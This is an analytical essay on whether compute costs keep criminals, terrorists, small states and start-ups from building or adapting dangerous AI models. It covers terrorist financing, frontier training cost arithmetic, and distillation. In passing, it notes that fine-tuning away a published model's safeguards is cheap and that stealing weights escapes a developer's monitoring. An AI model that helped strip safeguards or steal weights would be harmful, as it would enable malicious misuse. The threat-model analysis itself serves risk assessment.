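# Is the cost of compute what keeps small and malicious actors from dangerous AI?

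## What would it mean for compute to be the barrier, and for whom?

General-purpose AI models can write, answer questions, produce code and carry out tasks in many fields. Few organisations can afford to train the most capable ones, called frontier models. The computing power alone costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. But other developers publish models that anyone can download for free, and the research institute Epoch AI estimated that these lag the frontier by six months to a year. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a study of who might misuse such models, repeats that estimate. The cost of computing power therefore keeps almost everyone from building a frontier model, but almost anyone can still obtain a fairly good one. How much that cost matters to a criminal, a terrorist, a small state or an under-funded newcomer depends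 on what they want to do and what else they lack.

Computing power, or compute, is measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in hours of use of an AI chip (GPU-hours). Developers and users need it at three stages. The first, pretraining, usually uses the most compute. In pretraining, the model processes a very large body of data and adjusts its weights, which are billions of internal numbers, until it predicts that data well. Fine-tuning is a much smaller round of training that changes how an existing model behaves or what it does well. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall and colleagues, 2023) puts the compute, data and expertise needed for fine-tuning at orders of magnitude below what pretraining takes. Inference is running the finished model to get answers or actions from it. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Sella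 Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo gave a price for inference of under half a cent per 1,000 tokens for models of the GPT-4 generation, compared with an estimated $78 million to train GPT-4. Tokens are the units of text a model reads and writes, and 1,000 of them make roughly 750 English words.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. The developer can no longer recall it or see how people use it. A closed model stays on the servers of its developer or a licensed host, and customers use it through a website or programming interface. The company running the model can refuse requests, monitor accounts and ban users.

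### Two tests for a binding barrier

A barrier binds an actor if loosening it, with everything else unchanged, would let them achieve more. For compute, one test is whether actors who fail today would succeed if it were free, which identifies those kept out by price alone. A second test is whether doubling the price would make some of today's successful actors fail, since those actors can only just afford compute now.

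A hypothetical group wants to adapt a published model for a harmful project. It needs $2,000 for compute, one person who can train models, a specialised dataset and some physical materials. It has $10,000 and a programmer who can do the training, but neither the data nor the materials. If the project needs all four, the group can't carry it out, and the cost of compute isn't the reason. Free compute would still leave it without the data and materials, and if the price of compute doubled, it could still pay the $4,000.

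The tests can mislead in two ways. First, they can miss barriers when an actor lacks more than one input. In the same example, giving the group only the data or only the materials changes nothing, because it still lacks the other. Neither input passes the test by itself, though both are barriers. Similarly, for an actor who lacks both compute and skill, compute could start to pass the test once skill becomes easy to get. Second, one input can substitute for another. A group can use money to hire people, and compute can directly replace some skill. Zhang cites work by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which AI systems succeeded more often at cyberattack tasks when testers let them use more tokens. Where such substitution is possible, a smallest-number rule is too strict, and cheaper compute helps even a group whose main weakness is something other than compute.

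The attacks of September 11, 2001 are a well-documented case in which terrorists had access to more money than they needed. The 9/11 Commission, the official US inquiry, found that the plotters spent between $400,000 and $500,000 over nearly two years, at a time when al Qaeda's activities cost about $30 million a year. It concluded that if one source of funds had been lost, al Qaeda could easily have used another or taken money from a different project. Doubling the cost of the plot would probably not have stopped it. The commission also listed six requirements for an operation of that kind. One was the ability to raise and move money, and the others included leadership, communications, recruitment and the ability to move people.

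Immigration controls did stop some individual plotters. Ramzi Binalshibh, who had pledged himself to the plot in Afghanistan alongside its later pilots, applied four times for a US visa and never got one, because officials tended to suspect young Yemenis of planning to stay and work illegally. Mohamed al Kahtani, whom al Qaeda had picked as a hijacker, reached the airport in Orlando with $2,800 in cash before the authorities refused him entry, according to the 9/11 Commission's *The Financing of the 9/11 Plot*. It isn't obvious that more money would have helped either man. The commission staff's *Monograph on Terrorist Financing*, by Roth, Greenburg and Wille, draws a similar lesson for policy, calling it "necessary, but not sufficient" to make money harder for terrorists to get.

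### Three routes to a dangerous model

Compute weighs very differently on the three ways in which someone might come to hold a dangerous model.

**Training from scratch** means paying for pretraining. Compute is most plausibly the barrier on this route, and that will not change quickly. In an example from Chan and colleagues, a model costs $100 million to train and the cost of matching it halves every nine months. It then takes about twelve years before someone can match it for $1,000, and by that time the frontier has moved on. Know-how can shorten the wait, though anyone who steals it still needs chips. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* covers the theft of training methods, which can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen and could in some cases lower the barriers to dangerous capabilities.

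**Adapting a published model** starts from weights that somebody else has paid for. The newcomer fine-tunes them to remove the safeguards or add an ability the model lacked. Chan and colleagues thought compute would be the bottleneck for some actors on this route and expertise for others. They expected writing the code to be a minor obstacle, given the supply of tutorials and free software, and gathering the right data to be a bigger one in some domains. They thought removing safeguards would probably be very cheap, but were much less sure about adding new capabilities. Some companies also sell fine-tuning of their closed models. Their customers need even less equipment, but the company can inspect the training data and reject it.

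**Using a model as it comes** requires compute only for inference. An actor can do this openly, by running a published model or asking a closed one for help it gives anyone. An actor can also hide their purpose or identity from the company that runs a closed model, or steal the model's weights. A thief avoids at least hundreds of millions of dollars in training costs, by Nevo's estimate, and also escapes the company's monitoring. The thief must still pay for hardware to run the model and for the theft itself, which may cost more than the hardware if the company is well defended.

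"Dangerous" also needs narrowing. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use covers people who set out to do harm with a model, through fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions include unreliable systems and loss of control over them, and systemic risks include effects on jobs and on human autonomy. Asking whether a lack of compute keeps the wrong people out makes sense only for malicious use. A company that loses control of its own frontier model had enough compute to build it, and millions of paying customers can disrupt a labour market without anyone intending harm.

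### What attackers have had to spend

Whether a price is prohibitive depends on the purse. Zhang, in a master's project at Tsinghua University, describes possible misusers of AI by six attributes and ranks each in four or five tiers:

- technical sophistication, from typing requests into a chatbot to changing a model's weights and beyond
- prior domain knowledge, meaning what the actor already knows about biology, chemistry or hacking without any AI
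- organisational capacity, from a lone individual to an institution of a hundred people or more
- operational infrastructure, the equipment and access the actor has now
- financial capacity, what the actor could still buy
- time horizon, from under a day to more than six months

A profile combines all six, and Zhang stresses that no single tier determines how dangerous somebody is. A small cell of home-grown extremists might have little money and no laboratory but plenty of knowledge and patience. Compute has no row of its own. It falls partly under money and partly under infrastructure, where Zhang puts commercially available compute in the lowest tier, which covers what the general public can get.

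To set the money tiers, Zhang looked for clusters in what attackers have spent, then checked their boundaries against current prices for AI, hacking tools and laboratory equipment. The sums are in 2026 dollars.

| Tier | Budget | What attackers spent at this level | AI spending at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | under $1,000 | Stabbing of a British MP, 2010 (at most $75) | Consumer access to frontier models |
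| Low | $1,000 to $50,000 | Attempted train bombing in Germany, 2006; "underwear bomber", 2009 | Heavy paid use of models |
| Moderate | $50,000 to $1 million | September 11 attacks (about $900,000) | A set of AI chips for fine-tuning open-weight models |
| High | $1 million to $10 million | Campaigns of the Conti ransomware gang | Large-scale malicious fine-tuning |
| Substantial | over $10 million | Aum Shinrikyo's sarin programme (about $69 million) | Pretraining a frontier model |

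The lower tiers are based mainly on Oftedal (2015), *The financing of jihadi terrorist cells in Europe*, a study for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. Oftedal used court documents and press reports to study forty jihadi cells that plotted attacks in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013. Police broke up three of the plots before the plotters had spent anything. Seven plots cost less than $1,000, twenty cost between $1,000 and $10,000, five cost between $10,000 and $20,000, and three cost more than $20,000. There was too little information to estimate the cost of the other two. Nearly all the plots therefore belong in Zhang's Low tier or below it. Half of the cells paid for everything themselves, most often out of wages and savings. The low costs are partly deliberate. ICCT (2017), a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, observed that Islamic State and other jihadist groups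 try to keep the financial barriers to entry low so that even poor supporters can take part.

These numbers are rough. Oftedal counted only what a disrupted cell had spent by the time of its arrest, so the finished plots would have cost more. Estimates for the same attack also differ. The Madrid train bombings of 2004 are among Oftedal's three most expensive plots, at over $20,000, while the Washington Institute's *Follow the Money* (2008) puts them at about $10,000. The sample leaves out other ideologies and other parts of the world, and it covers only the 40 best-documented of the 110 cells known to have plotted attacks in the region over those years.

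Lack of money did sometimes hold these people back. In almost a third of the cases, Oftedal found explicit signs that the cell, or some of its members, were short of it. Several members of a network that planned to attack the US embassy in Paris could not afford the journey to Afghanistan for training. In an intercepted phone call, a member of another cell, who was in Sarajevo to buy weapons and explosives, said that "the problem is we need more money". Cells also seem to fit their plans to their means. None of the three most expensive plots was self-financed, while six of the seven that cost less than $1,000 were. A list of past spending shows what people did with the budgets they had, and some of them would have tried something bigger with more. But more money did not go with more success: 53 per cent of the fully self-financed cells carried out their attack, compared with 21 per cent of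 those with outside support. Bigger plots involve more people and more foreign contacts, which may make them easier for the police to detect, though we cannot tell the cause from Oftedal's numbers.

A project can also look cheap because somebody else has already paid for a large part of it. The European cells used propaganda and training camps that larger networks abroad had built, and Oftedal thinks they would otherwise have spent more. Zhang's $900,000 for the September 11 attack is about the top of the commission's range after inflation, and the commission's staff left the training camps out of that range because al Qaeda ran them anyway. An organisation starting from nothing could not have carried out the attack for that sum. Similarly, fine-tuning an open-weight model is cheap because the developer has already paid for pretraining.

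There is very little evidence at the top of the scale. Zhang calls the Substantial tier a preliminary attempt, since expensive operations are rare and outsiders find it hard to reconstruct how their organisers paid for them. Its only example of an attacker is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make nuclear and chemical weapons in the 1990s and released sarin, a nerve agent, in 1995. Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016) conclude that the cult's fantastical thinking, ideology and erratic leaders held back its programme despite considerable wealth. The tier has no upper limit, so it includes both a chemical weapons programme at $69 million and the pretraining of frontier models. That $69 million is the largest sum in Zhang's record of attacks, and it is close to what Nevo quoted for training GPT-4, a 2023 model that is now several generations old.

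### Four actors, four different shortages

Zhang describes two profiles in detail. One is a radicalised graduate student in microbiology who acts alone, has access to a university laboratory, can spend months on the project and has less than $1,000. Free compute would do little for this person, who would still lack the skill and colleagues to train a model from scratch and can already use an existing one for almost nothing. Zhang suspects that a model would help most as a planning aid, since the student knows the science but struggles with logistics.

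The other profile is a criminal group of five with rented infrastructure and a budget of $50,000 to $1 million. They want a quick return, so their time horizon is a week at most. They have some fluency with AI but know little about their targets. Their budget covers a single high-end AI chip, for which Zhang quotes a price of roughly $40,000, and would also cover a great deal of paid model use. A doubled price would reduce their profit. They mostly lack knowledge about whom to attack and how, which they might hope to get from the model. Larger gangs have bigger budgets, as the table's entry for Conti suggests.

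Such people are also hard to profile exactly. Zhang rates the student's technical sophistication at the second tier, defined as running one's own copy of a model, but describes the student as having hardly any experience beyond consumer chatbots, which is the definition of the first tier.

A small state differs on nearly every attribute. It can employ hundreds of people for years, build its own facilities, and spend more than $10 million on a project it cares about. If it wants to train a model from scratch and has the engineers but not the chips, it may well be the actor for whom compute is the barrier. If it lacks the engineers too, even free chips would not help. It also has other options, including theft and using a published model, which costs a state no more than it costs a student. States are a worry even if they don't build frontier models. In February 2026, according to Zhang, Anthropic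 said that it could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" to develop weapons of mass destruction.

A legitimate start-up has no harmful aim, so it can openly raise capital, rent chips and hire staff. To compete with the leading companies, it has to train its own models, and whether it can exist at all can depend on the price of compute. It is the most likely of the four to pass both tests. Its success also affects the others indirectly. When cheaper compute lets more companies train strong models, and some of them publish the weights, the student and the gang get models they could never have trained.

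AI companies have to make assumptions about such actors when they test their models, and most have left those assumptions vague. Their public frontier safety policies set out which severe harms they will test for and what they will do if a model crosses a danger threshold. Zhang collected every description of a possible attacker from the twelve policies available on 21 April 2026, for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Amazon writes of "a non-subject matter expert", Google DeepMind of "low to medium resourced actors", and Microsoft of "a well-resourced and expert actor". Anthropic is somewhat more concrete on weapons. It describes people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, at one level and "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" at another. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia describe no attacker in either field.

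Only Magic, a small AI company, specifies how much the attacker can spend. Its July 2024 policy describes a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and "$1m in compute" on breaking critical infrastructure. A developer can test a model against that profile, though few undergraduates would have $1m, which is more than the September 11 plotters had. "Well-resourced" is too vague to test against, since a reader might take it to mean $100,000, enough to fine-tune a published model, or $100 million, enough to have paid for GPT-4.

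The vagueness about attackers is greatest for open-weight models, which an attacker needs the least compute to misuse. Zhang found that the major developers of these models, including DeepSeek and MiniMax, had mostly published no account of the people they are guarding against. Anyone can adapt these companies' models, and the companies cannot withdraw a model once they have released it.

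## What does it cost to train a frontier model from scratch?

The cost of pretraining depends mostly on how much arithmetic it takes. Developers often don't disclose that amount, but outsiders can estimate it if they know how many parameters (weights) the model has and how many tokens of text it was trained on.

### From operations to dollars

When a model reads a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. During training, the computer then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. The standard estimate is therefore:

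operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

The Chinese company DeepSeek published enough about DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, for anyone to do the sum. The model has 671 billion parameters, but each token passes through only about 37 billion of them, a design known as mixture-of-experts. Only these active parameters count towards the estimate. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives:

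6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

If every token had passed through all 671 billion parameters, training would have taken about 18 times as many.

The next step is to turn operations into money. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

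DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800 chip, which has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At that speed, the training would have taken about 920,000 GPU-hours. According to DeepSeek, it actually took 2.788 million, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. That implies a utilisation, the fraction of peak speed achieved in practice, of about a third. At a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the run cost about $5.6 million.

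The estimate would be much less precise without DeepSeek's own count of GPU-hours. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent for pretraining and a price of $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. Across those ranges, the same 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations could cost from $4 million to $18 million. They also assume a lower utilisation for reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces whatever worked, so a model that gets a lot of this practice costs more per operation.

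DeepSeek-V3 was cheap for its time. Josephson (2025) reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the final run for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, took 30.84 million hours on more powerful chips. At the same $2 an hour, that would cost about $62 million. Josephson attributes DeepSeek's savings to better methods, including the mixture-of-experts design, which the company developed while US export controls limited its access to the best chips.

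### What the $5.6 million leaves out

The $5.6 million is the price of one successful training run on rented chips. It doesn't include the costs of failed runs, the experiments DeepSeek used to decide what to build, staff wages, collecting and preparing the data, or buying a cluster.

Experiments are probably the largest of these. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it went on the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for work such as tests at various scales, generating artificial training data and basic research. This was the only such estimate until Denain and Wu studied the accounts that two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to publish when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. They compared each company's reported R&D compute spending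 with their own estimate of what its released models had cost to train. Final runs made up 22.6 per cent of the total at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai.

These percentages are rough. MiniMax's depends heavily on one model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, the company's share falls to about 12 per cent. Z.ai's R&D figure leaves out the hardware it owns, so its true share may be lower. But all three companies spent most of the money on something other than the final run. If DeepSeek's share was similar, a $5.6 million run would imply between $25 million and $58 million of research compute.

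A newcomer that copies what the leaders have found to work should need fewer experiments and so spend relatively more on final runs. Denain and Wu looked for signs of this, and MiniMax seems to fit. Anthropic has accused it of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude to distill the model, which means training its own models on Claude's answers. Z.ai doesn't fit, since the share it spends on final runs is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu acknowledge that three companies are too few to settle the matter. Still, MiniMax and Z.ai both spent much more on experiments than on final runs, and Epoch AI concludes in a separate article that learning from others hasn't been enough to remove the cost of experiments.

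Josephson offers one reason why it is hard to experiment cheaply. Josephson and colleagues at the University of Chicago sorted improvements in training methods into those that help models of any size and those that help only large ones. They tested several on a small model with 165 million parameters, measuring how much more compute it would have needed to do equally well without them. Three improvements of the first kind together cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. Historically, improvements that help only large models have brought much larger gains. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cuts the compute needed for large models by a factor of 10 to 50. A developer who can afford only small experiments might therefore discard the most valuable ideas because they seem not to help.

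The researcher Tom Davidson objects that developers can extrapolate from smaller tests. Josephson replies that a "small" test at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of top-end chips, more than most independent researchers can get. The team's own experiments were tiny, so their evidence for the claim comes largely from the published literature. The claim also matters less to someone who only wants to catch up, because the transformer has been public since 2017 and DeepSeek has published its methods.

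Buying the chips costs far more than renting them for a single run. Completing 2.788 million GPU-hours in two months takes about 1,900 chips running at once. Zhang quotes about $40,000 for a high-end chip, so buying that many would cost over $75 million, not counting servers, networking or a building. At the largest scale, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate.

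### Chips, staff and everything else

The Chinese listing documents also show unusually clearly what an AI company spends on things other than compute. Epoch AI compared these figures with estimates for Anthropic, which it compiled from press reports of the company's finances in 2025. All sums are in millions of dollars, with the share of total spending in brackets.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
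|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Total spending | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| R&D compute | 4,100 (42%) | 142 (45%) | 183 (59%) |
| Compute for serving customers | 2,700 (28%) | 38 (12%) | 9 (3%) |
| Staff | 2,900 (30%), including all other costs | 48 (15%) | 72 (23%) |
| Other | counted under staff | 86 (27%) | 48 (15%) |

R&D compute is the largest item at all three companies. The MiniMax figure is somewhat uncertain, because Denain and Wu give almost the same sum, $141 million, for a period one quarter longer. At least one of the two figures must be slightly off, but not by enough to change the overall conclusion.

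In older estimates, staff made up a larger share of the cost. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimated the cost of developing individual models by spreading the price of the hardware over its useful life and charging each model for the time it used. In Epoch AI's summary of the work, hardware made up 47 to 67 per cent of the cost of developing a model, research staff 29 to 49 per cent and energy 2 to 6 per cent. Besides chips, the hardware included servers, at 15 to 22 per cent of the total cost, and the network connecting them, at 9 to 13 per cent.

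These shares aren't directly comparable with the company accounts, which cover everything a business does. A fairer comparison is between staff costs and R&D compute alone. Staff costs are then 25 per cent of the two combined at MiniMax and 28 per cent at Z.ai, just below the old range, even though they include employees who do no research. Salaries may be lower in China, so this doesn't prove that compute has become a larger share of the cost everywhere. Energy's share is so low that free electricity would probably do little for a newcomer who can't pay for the hardware.

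### The bill in 2026

Leading developers no longer publish the details used in the formula, so estimates for the newest models are less certain than the one for DeepSeek-V3. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the most expensive training run to date using Epoch AI's database, adjusted for inflation. As of July 2026, the record stood at hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. Some insiders expected more. Cottier and colleagues quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that developers would probably spend close to a billion dollars on a single run as early as 2024. Cottier and colleagues themselves projected that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027, which still looks plausible.

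Total research spending is now much larger than the cost of any one training run. Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, ahead of a stock market listing. It spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of the year, most of it on R&D, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Research compute therefore took at least $4.5 billion in six months, more than Epoch AI's estimate for all of 2025. Epoch AI reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If research still took more than half, Anthropic was by then spending on research compute at a rate of about $20 billion a year or more.

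OpenAI operates on a similar scale. Epoch AI estimates that the company used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 across research, training and serving customers. The world total has since reached the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023. A tenth of that would be 2 million chips, which could complete DeepSeek-V3's final training run in under an hour and a half if the work could be divided among all of them.

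Even a company with this much money worries about getting enough chips. Anthropic told investors that it depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute" and faces intense competition for it, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). It has committed to between $542 billion and $567 billion of future spending, in some cases under contracts of up to 20 years. Its main suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, could also prioritize their own AI products when allocating compute. A newcomer who wants tens of thousands of chips at short notice has to compete with buyers like these, so the hourly price of a single chip probably understates what a large cluster would cost.

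### Who cannot pay

The radicalised student described earlier has less than $1,000, enough to rent about 500 GPU-hours. DeepSeek-V3's final run took more than 5,000 times as many. The criminal group of five has at most $1 million and could pay for less than a fifth of that run. A ransomware gang with several million dollars might just manage the whole run if it already knew exactly what to do and nothing went wrong. None of them has nearly enough money to train a 2026 frontier model.

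Collecting cheap chips from many places doesn't avoid this cost. During training, thousands of chips work on the same model and constantly exchange results, so developers pack them into one building and connect them with very fast links. Gaming cards in scattered homes would sit idle most of the time while data moved over the internet, and a single card doesn't have enough memory to hold a large model.

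Aum Shinrikyo is a closer case. Its $69 million would have covered the research compute for a model like DeepSeek-V3, which might cost $25 million to $58 million. That would have left $11 million to $44 million for everything else, and the result would have been comparable to a model that is now two years old. Few such groups have ever had that much money, and those that have could download DeepSeek-V3 for free instead.

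Small states and start-ups have better prospects. A government that could find a few hundred million dollars a year could match what MiniMax or Z.ai spent in 2025, and Z.ai shows how far a developer can get from that start. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found the model about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2. GLM-5.2 was released in June 2026 and GPT-5.2 the previous December, so Z.ai was around six months behind. It managed this on revenue of only $105 million in 2025 because investors were willing to fund it. They valued the company at $7 billion when it listed, and at about $65 billion by July 2026.

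Z.ai's spending in the first half of 2025 was more than eleven times its revenue. If compute had cost twice as much, the company would have had to raise another $192 million from investors for those six months or train less. A company with less patient backers might have given up. So the cost of compute does constrain training a frontier model from scratch, at least for newcomers who have the engineers and want to catch up with the leaders.

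Compute isn't the only prohibitive cost, though. With free compute, Z.ai would still have spent $120 million in those six months, including $72 million on staff. A group with no customers could do without some of those people, but paying even a much smaller research team would exhaust the criminal group's budget.

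## Do talent, data and know-how hold newcomers back more than hardware?

During a large training run, engineers have to keep thousands of chips working together for weeks, choose the data, and work out what to change when something goes wrong. Papers and manuals explain only part of this. The rest is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing, and few organisations train models large enough to provide that experience.

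Engineers tune settings such as how strongly each batch of text changes the weights, and a bad choice can waste weeks of computing before anyone notices. They clean the data by removing duplicates, spam and errors, and decide how much code and mathematics to include. For reinforcement learning, they build environments, which are practice tasks with a way to check success. One might be a broken program with tests that pass only once the model has fixed it.

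Leading companies pay well for these skills and guard what their staff learn. Epoch AI puts the pay of a junior research scientist at OpenAI or Anthropic at about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. When METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

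### What AI researchers said they lacked

In June and July 2022, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) asked AI researchers in universities and companies what limited their work. The dates come from CSET's *Compute Survey 2022*, an online archive of the questionnaire and code. CSET's 2023 report used more than 400 responses, and *Resource Democratization*, a 2024 conference paper by Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, uses more than 500.

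Respondents worried more about talent than about compute. More of them named talent than compute as important to a project's success, as a limit on which projects they took on, and as a priority if they had more money. They also rejected projects more often for lack of data than for lack of compute. Academics spent less on compute than researchers in industry, but reported similar hardware use and similar worries.

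Compute mattered more once a project was under way. Over three quarters of the researchers surveyed cited trouble getting enough of it as a reason for revising a project, according to *The AI innovation race*, a summary of the survey by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. A shortage of compute therefore seems to make projects smaller, while a shortage of people or data more often prevents them. Many research projects are still worth doing at a smaller size, but a newcomer who wants to match a frontier model can't shrink the project much without giving up on that goal.

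Respondents also expected compute to become less important. Fifty-nine per cent said it had contributed most to AI progress over the previous ten years, but only 40 per cent thought it would contribute most over the next ten. CSET warned that researchers might be overrating the importance of their own work.

The survey is weak evidence about frontier models today. It took place before the release of ChatGPT, and few respondents can have worked on anything like a frontier training run. Those who used the most compute worried more about getting enough of it and more often made it their top budget priority. People without access to thousands of chips also have little reason to plan projects that need them, so the survey may have missed projects that a lack of compute ruled out. Micah Musser, the report's lead author, argued in The Hill that policy should suit the whole AI field and not just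 "a few important but anomalous language models". However, a newcomer to the frontier has to match those models.

### Entrants with chips and entrants without

Actual newcomers are better evidence, although they are few and differ in many ways. Elon Musk's company xAI started in 2023 and quickly acquired one of the world's largest collections of AI chips. Epoch AI thinks xAI probably used compute inefficiently in making Grok 3 and Grok 4, so having more hardware than most rivals didn't give it their skill. Both models were still among the strongest of their day, so the company seems to have used its chips to make up for some of what it didn't know.

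Thinking Machines, an American start-up with several former OpenAI researchers, had experienced people from the beginning. It pretrained its own model, Inkling, but started the fine-tuning with data generated by Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The source is *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an article by the investor Sequoia Capital arguing that American companies should be free to learn from American models too. Even a team that could pretrain its own model found it worthwhile to use data from another company's model.

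Chinese developers have the opposite problem to xAI. They have capable engineers but, because of US export controls, too few chips. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, by Epoch AI's count. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open-weight model Olmo 3, thinks that Chinese and Western companies have very similar access to talent, and that some developers have more money than they can spend on research compute because they can't get the hardware (Interconnects, *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*). Epoch AI, however, thinks the companies with the most compute probably also have the best researchers, partly because they pay more.

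If Lambert is right, these developers come close to a natural experiment. They have skilled staff and money but lack chips, and they have stayed somewhat but not far behind the frontier. More chips would probably help them catch up, but lower prices might not, because export controls limit how many chips they can buy at any price. Tang Jie, Z.ai's co-founder and chief scientist, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

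### Making up for missing compute

Epoch AI asks whether a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute could still compete with them by being more efficient. It considers three ways to do this: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the outputs of their models. A method narrows the gap only if it helps the developer with less compute more than it helps the leaders.

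A shortage of chips can encourage invention. DeepSeek devised influential ways to save memory and computation, and a company with small training runs loses less when an untried idea fails. But testing ideas also takes compute, and some of the best ones pay off only in large models. Josephson gives the example of multi-query attention, a technique that reduces the memory a model needs. Its benefits were not obvious in 2019, when researchers tested it mainly on small models for which memory was hardly a concern, but it became important as models grew. Some know-how therefore comes from having compute, so it is hard to say which of the two a newcomer lacks. Epoch AI concludes that invention probably favours the companies that already have the most chips.

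Newcomers who copy others don't have to discover for themselves what works. Researchers change jobs and talk to each other, and outsiders can reconstruct methods from what companies publish. Sometimes outsiders only need to know that something is possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other developers released similar models within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, compared with a very speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1.

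Epoch AI still doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold difference. Even a company that understood a rival's new method on the day of release might need three months to train a model with it, and the rival would keep improving in the meantime. The leaders can copy too, especially from Chinese developers who publish their methods and weights.

Epoch AI finds the third approach, distillation, the most promising for companies short of compute. It thinks distillation could let a developer come close to the broad abilities of frontier models with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. For a narrow set of abilities, the reduction can be much larger.

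### How distillation replaces data and know-how

To distill a model, a developer sends many questions or tasks to a strong model, the teacher, and collects its answers. The developer then trains another model, the student, to predict those answers as it would learn from any other text. The developer doesn't need to see the teacher's weights.

Distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher model's answers, replaces data because the teacher generates worked examples that would otherwise have to come from paid experts or a long search through existing text. It also replaces some know-how. The teacher's answers reflect the data cleaning, tuning and practice that went into building the teacher, so the student can gain some of the benefits without its developer learning to do that work.

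Small datasets can be useful. In a November 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. They then trained Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes this and many other cases from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and other documents. States can also use the method. AsiaOne's earlier *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) draws on a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents that found military researchers training on the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models.

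The training itself is cheap if the student is a published model. According to Epoch AI, it is possible to distill DeepSeek-R1 with around 4 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek-V3 needed for pretraining. By the same formula as before, one pass through those tokens with a student of 32 billion parameters takes:

6 × 32 billion × 4 billion ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ operations

At a third of the peak speed of DeepSeek's chips, that takes about 650 GPU-hours, or $1,300 at $2 an hour. Several passes would cost proportionately more, and the developer must also pay for the teacher's answers. Even so, this costs thousands of times less than DeepSeek-V3's final run.

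How much the student learns depends on its size and on the subject. R1 scores 97.3 per cent on MATH, a test of competition mathematics, and 71.5 per cent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Its 32-billion-parameter student scores 94.3 and 62.1 per cent. A student with 7 billion parameters scores 92.8 per cent on MATH but only 49.1 on GPQA, and one with 1.5 billion scores 33.8 on GPQA, where guessing would give about 25. Small students can learn to solve mathematics problems quite well, but they seem to store less scientific knowledge.

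The student's developer still needs expertise. Lambert reports many cases in which outputs from a particular teacher unexpectedly made the student worse, and calls distillation "fundamentally a research problem". His later article, *How distillation is used today*, adds that the strongest model often isn't the best teacher, and that the hardest part is now getting good prompts, the questions and tasks to give the teacher. Distillation also gives a model only a start. To become one of the best, the student must then go through reinforcement learning, where it has to generate its own attempts because the teacher can't do so for it. Generating these attempts takes up most of the compute at that stage.

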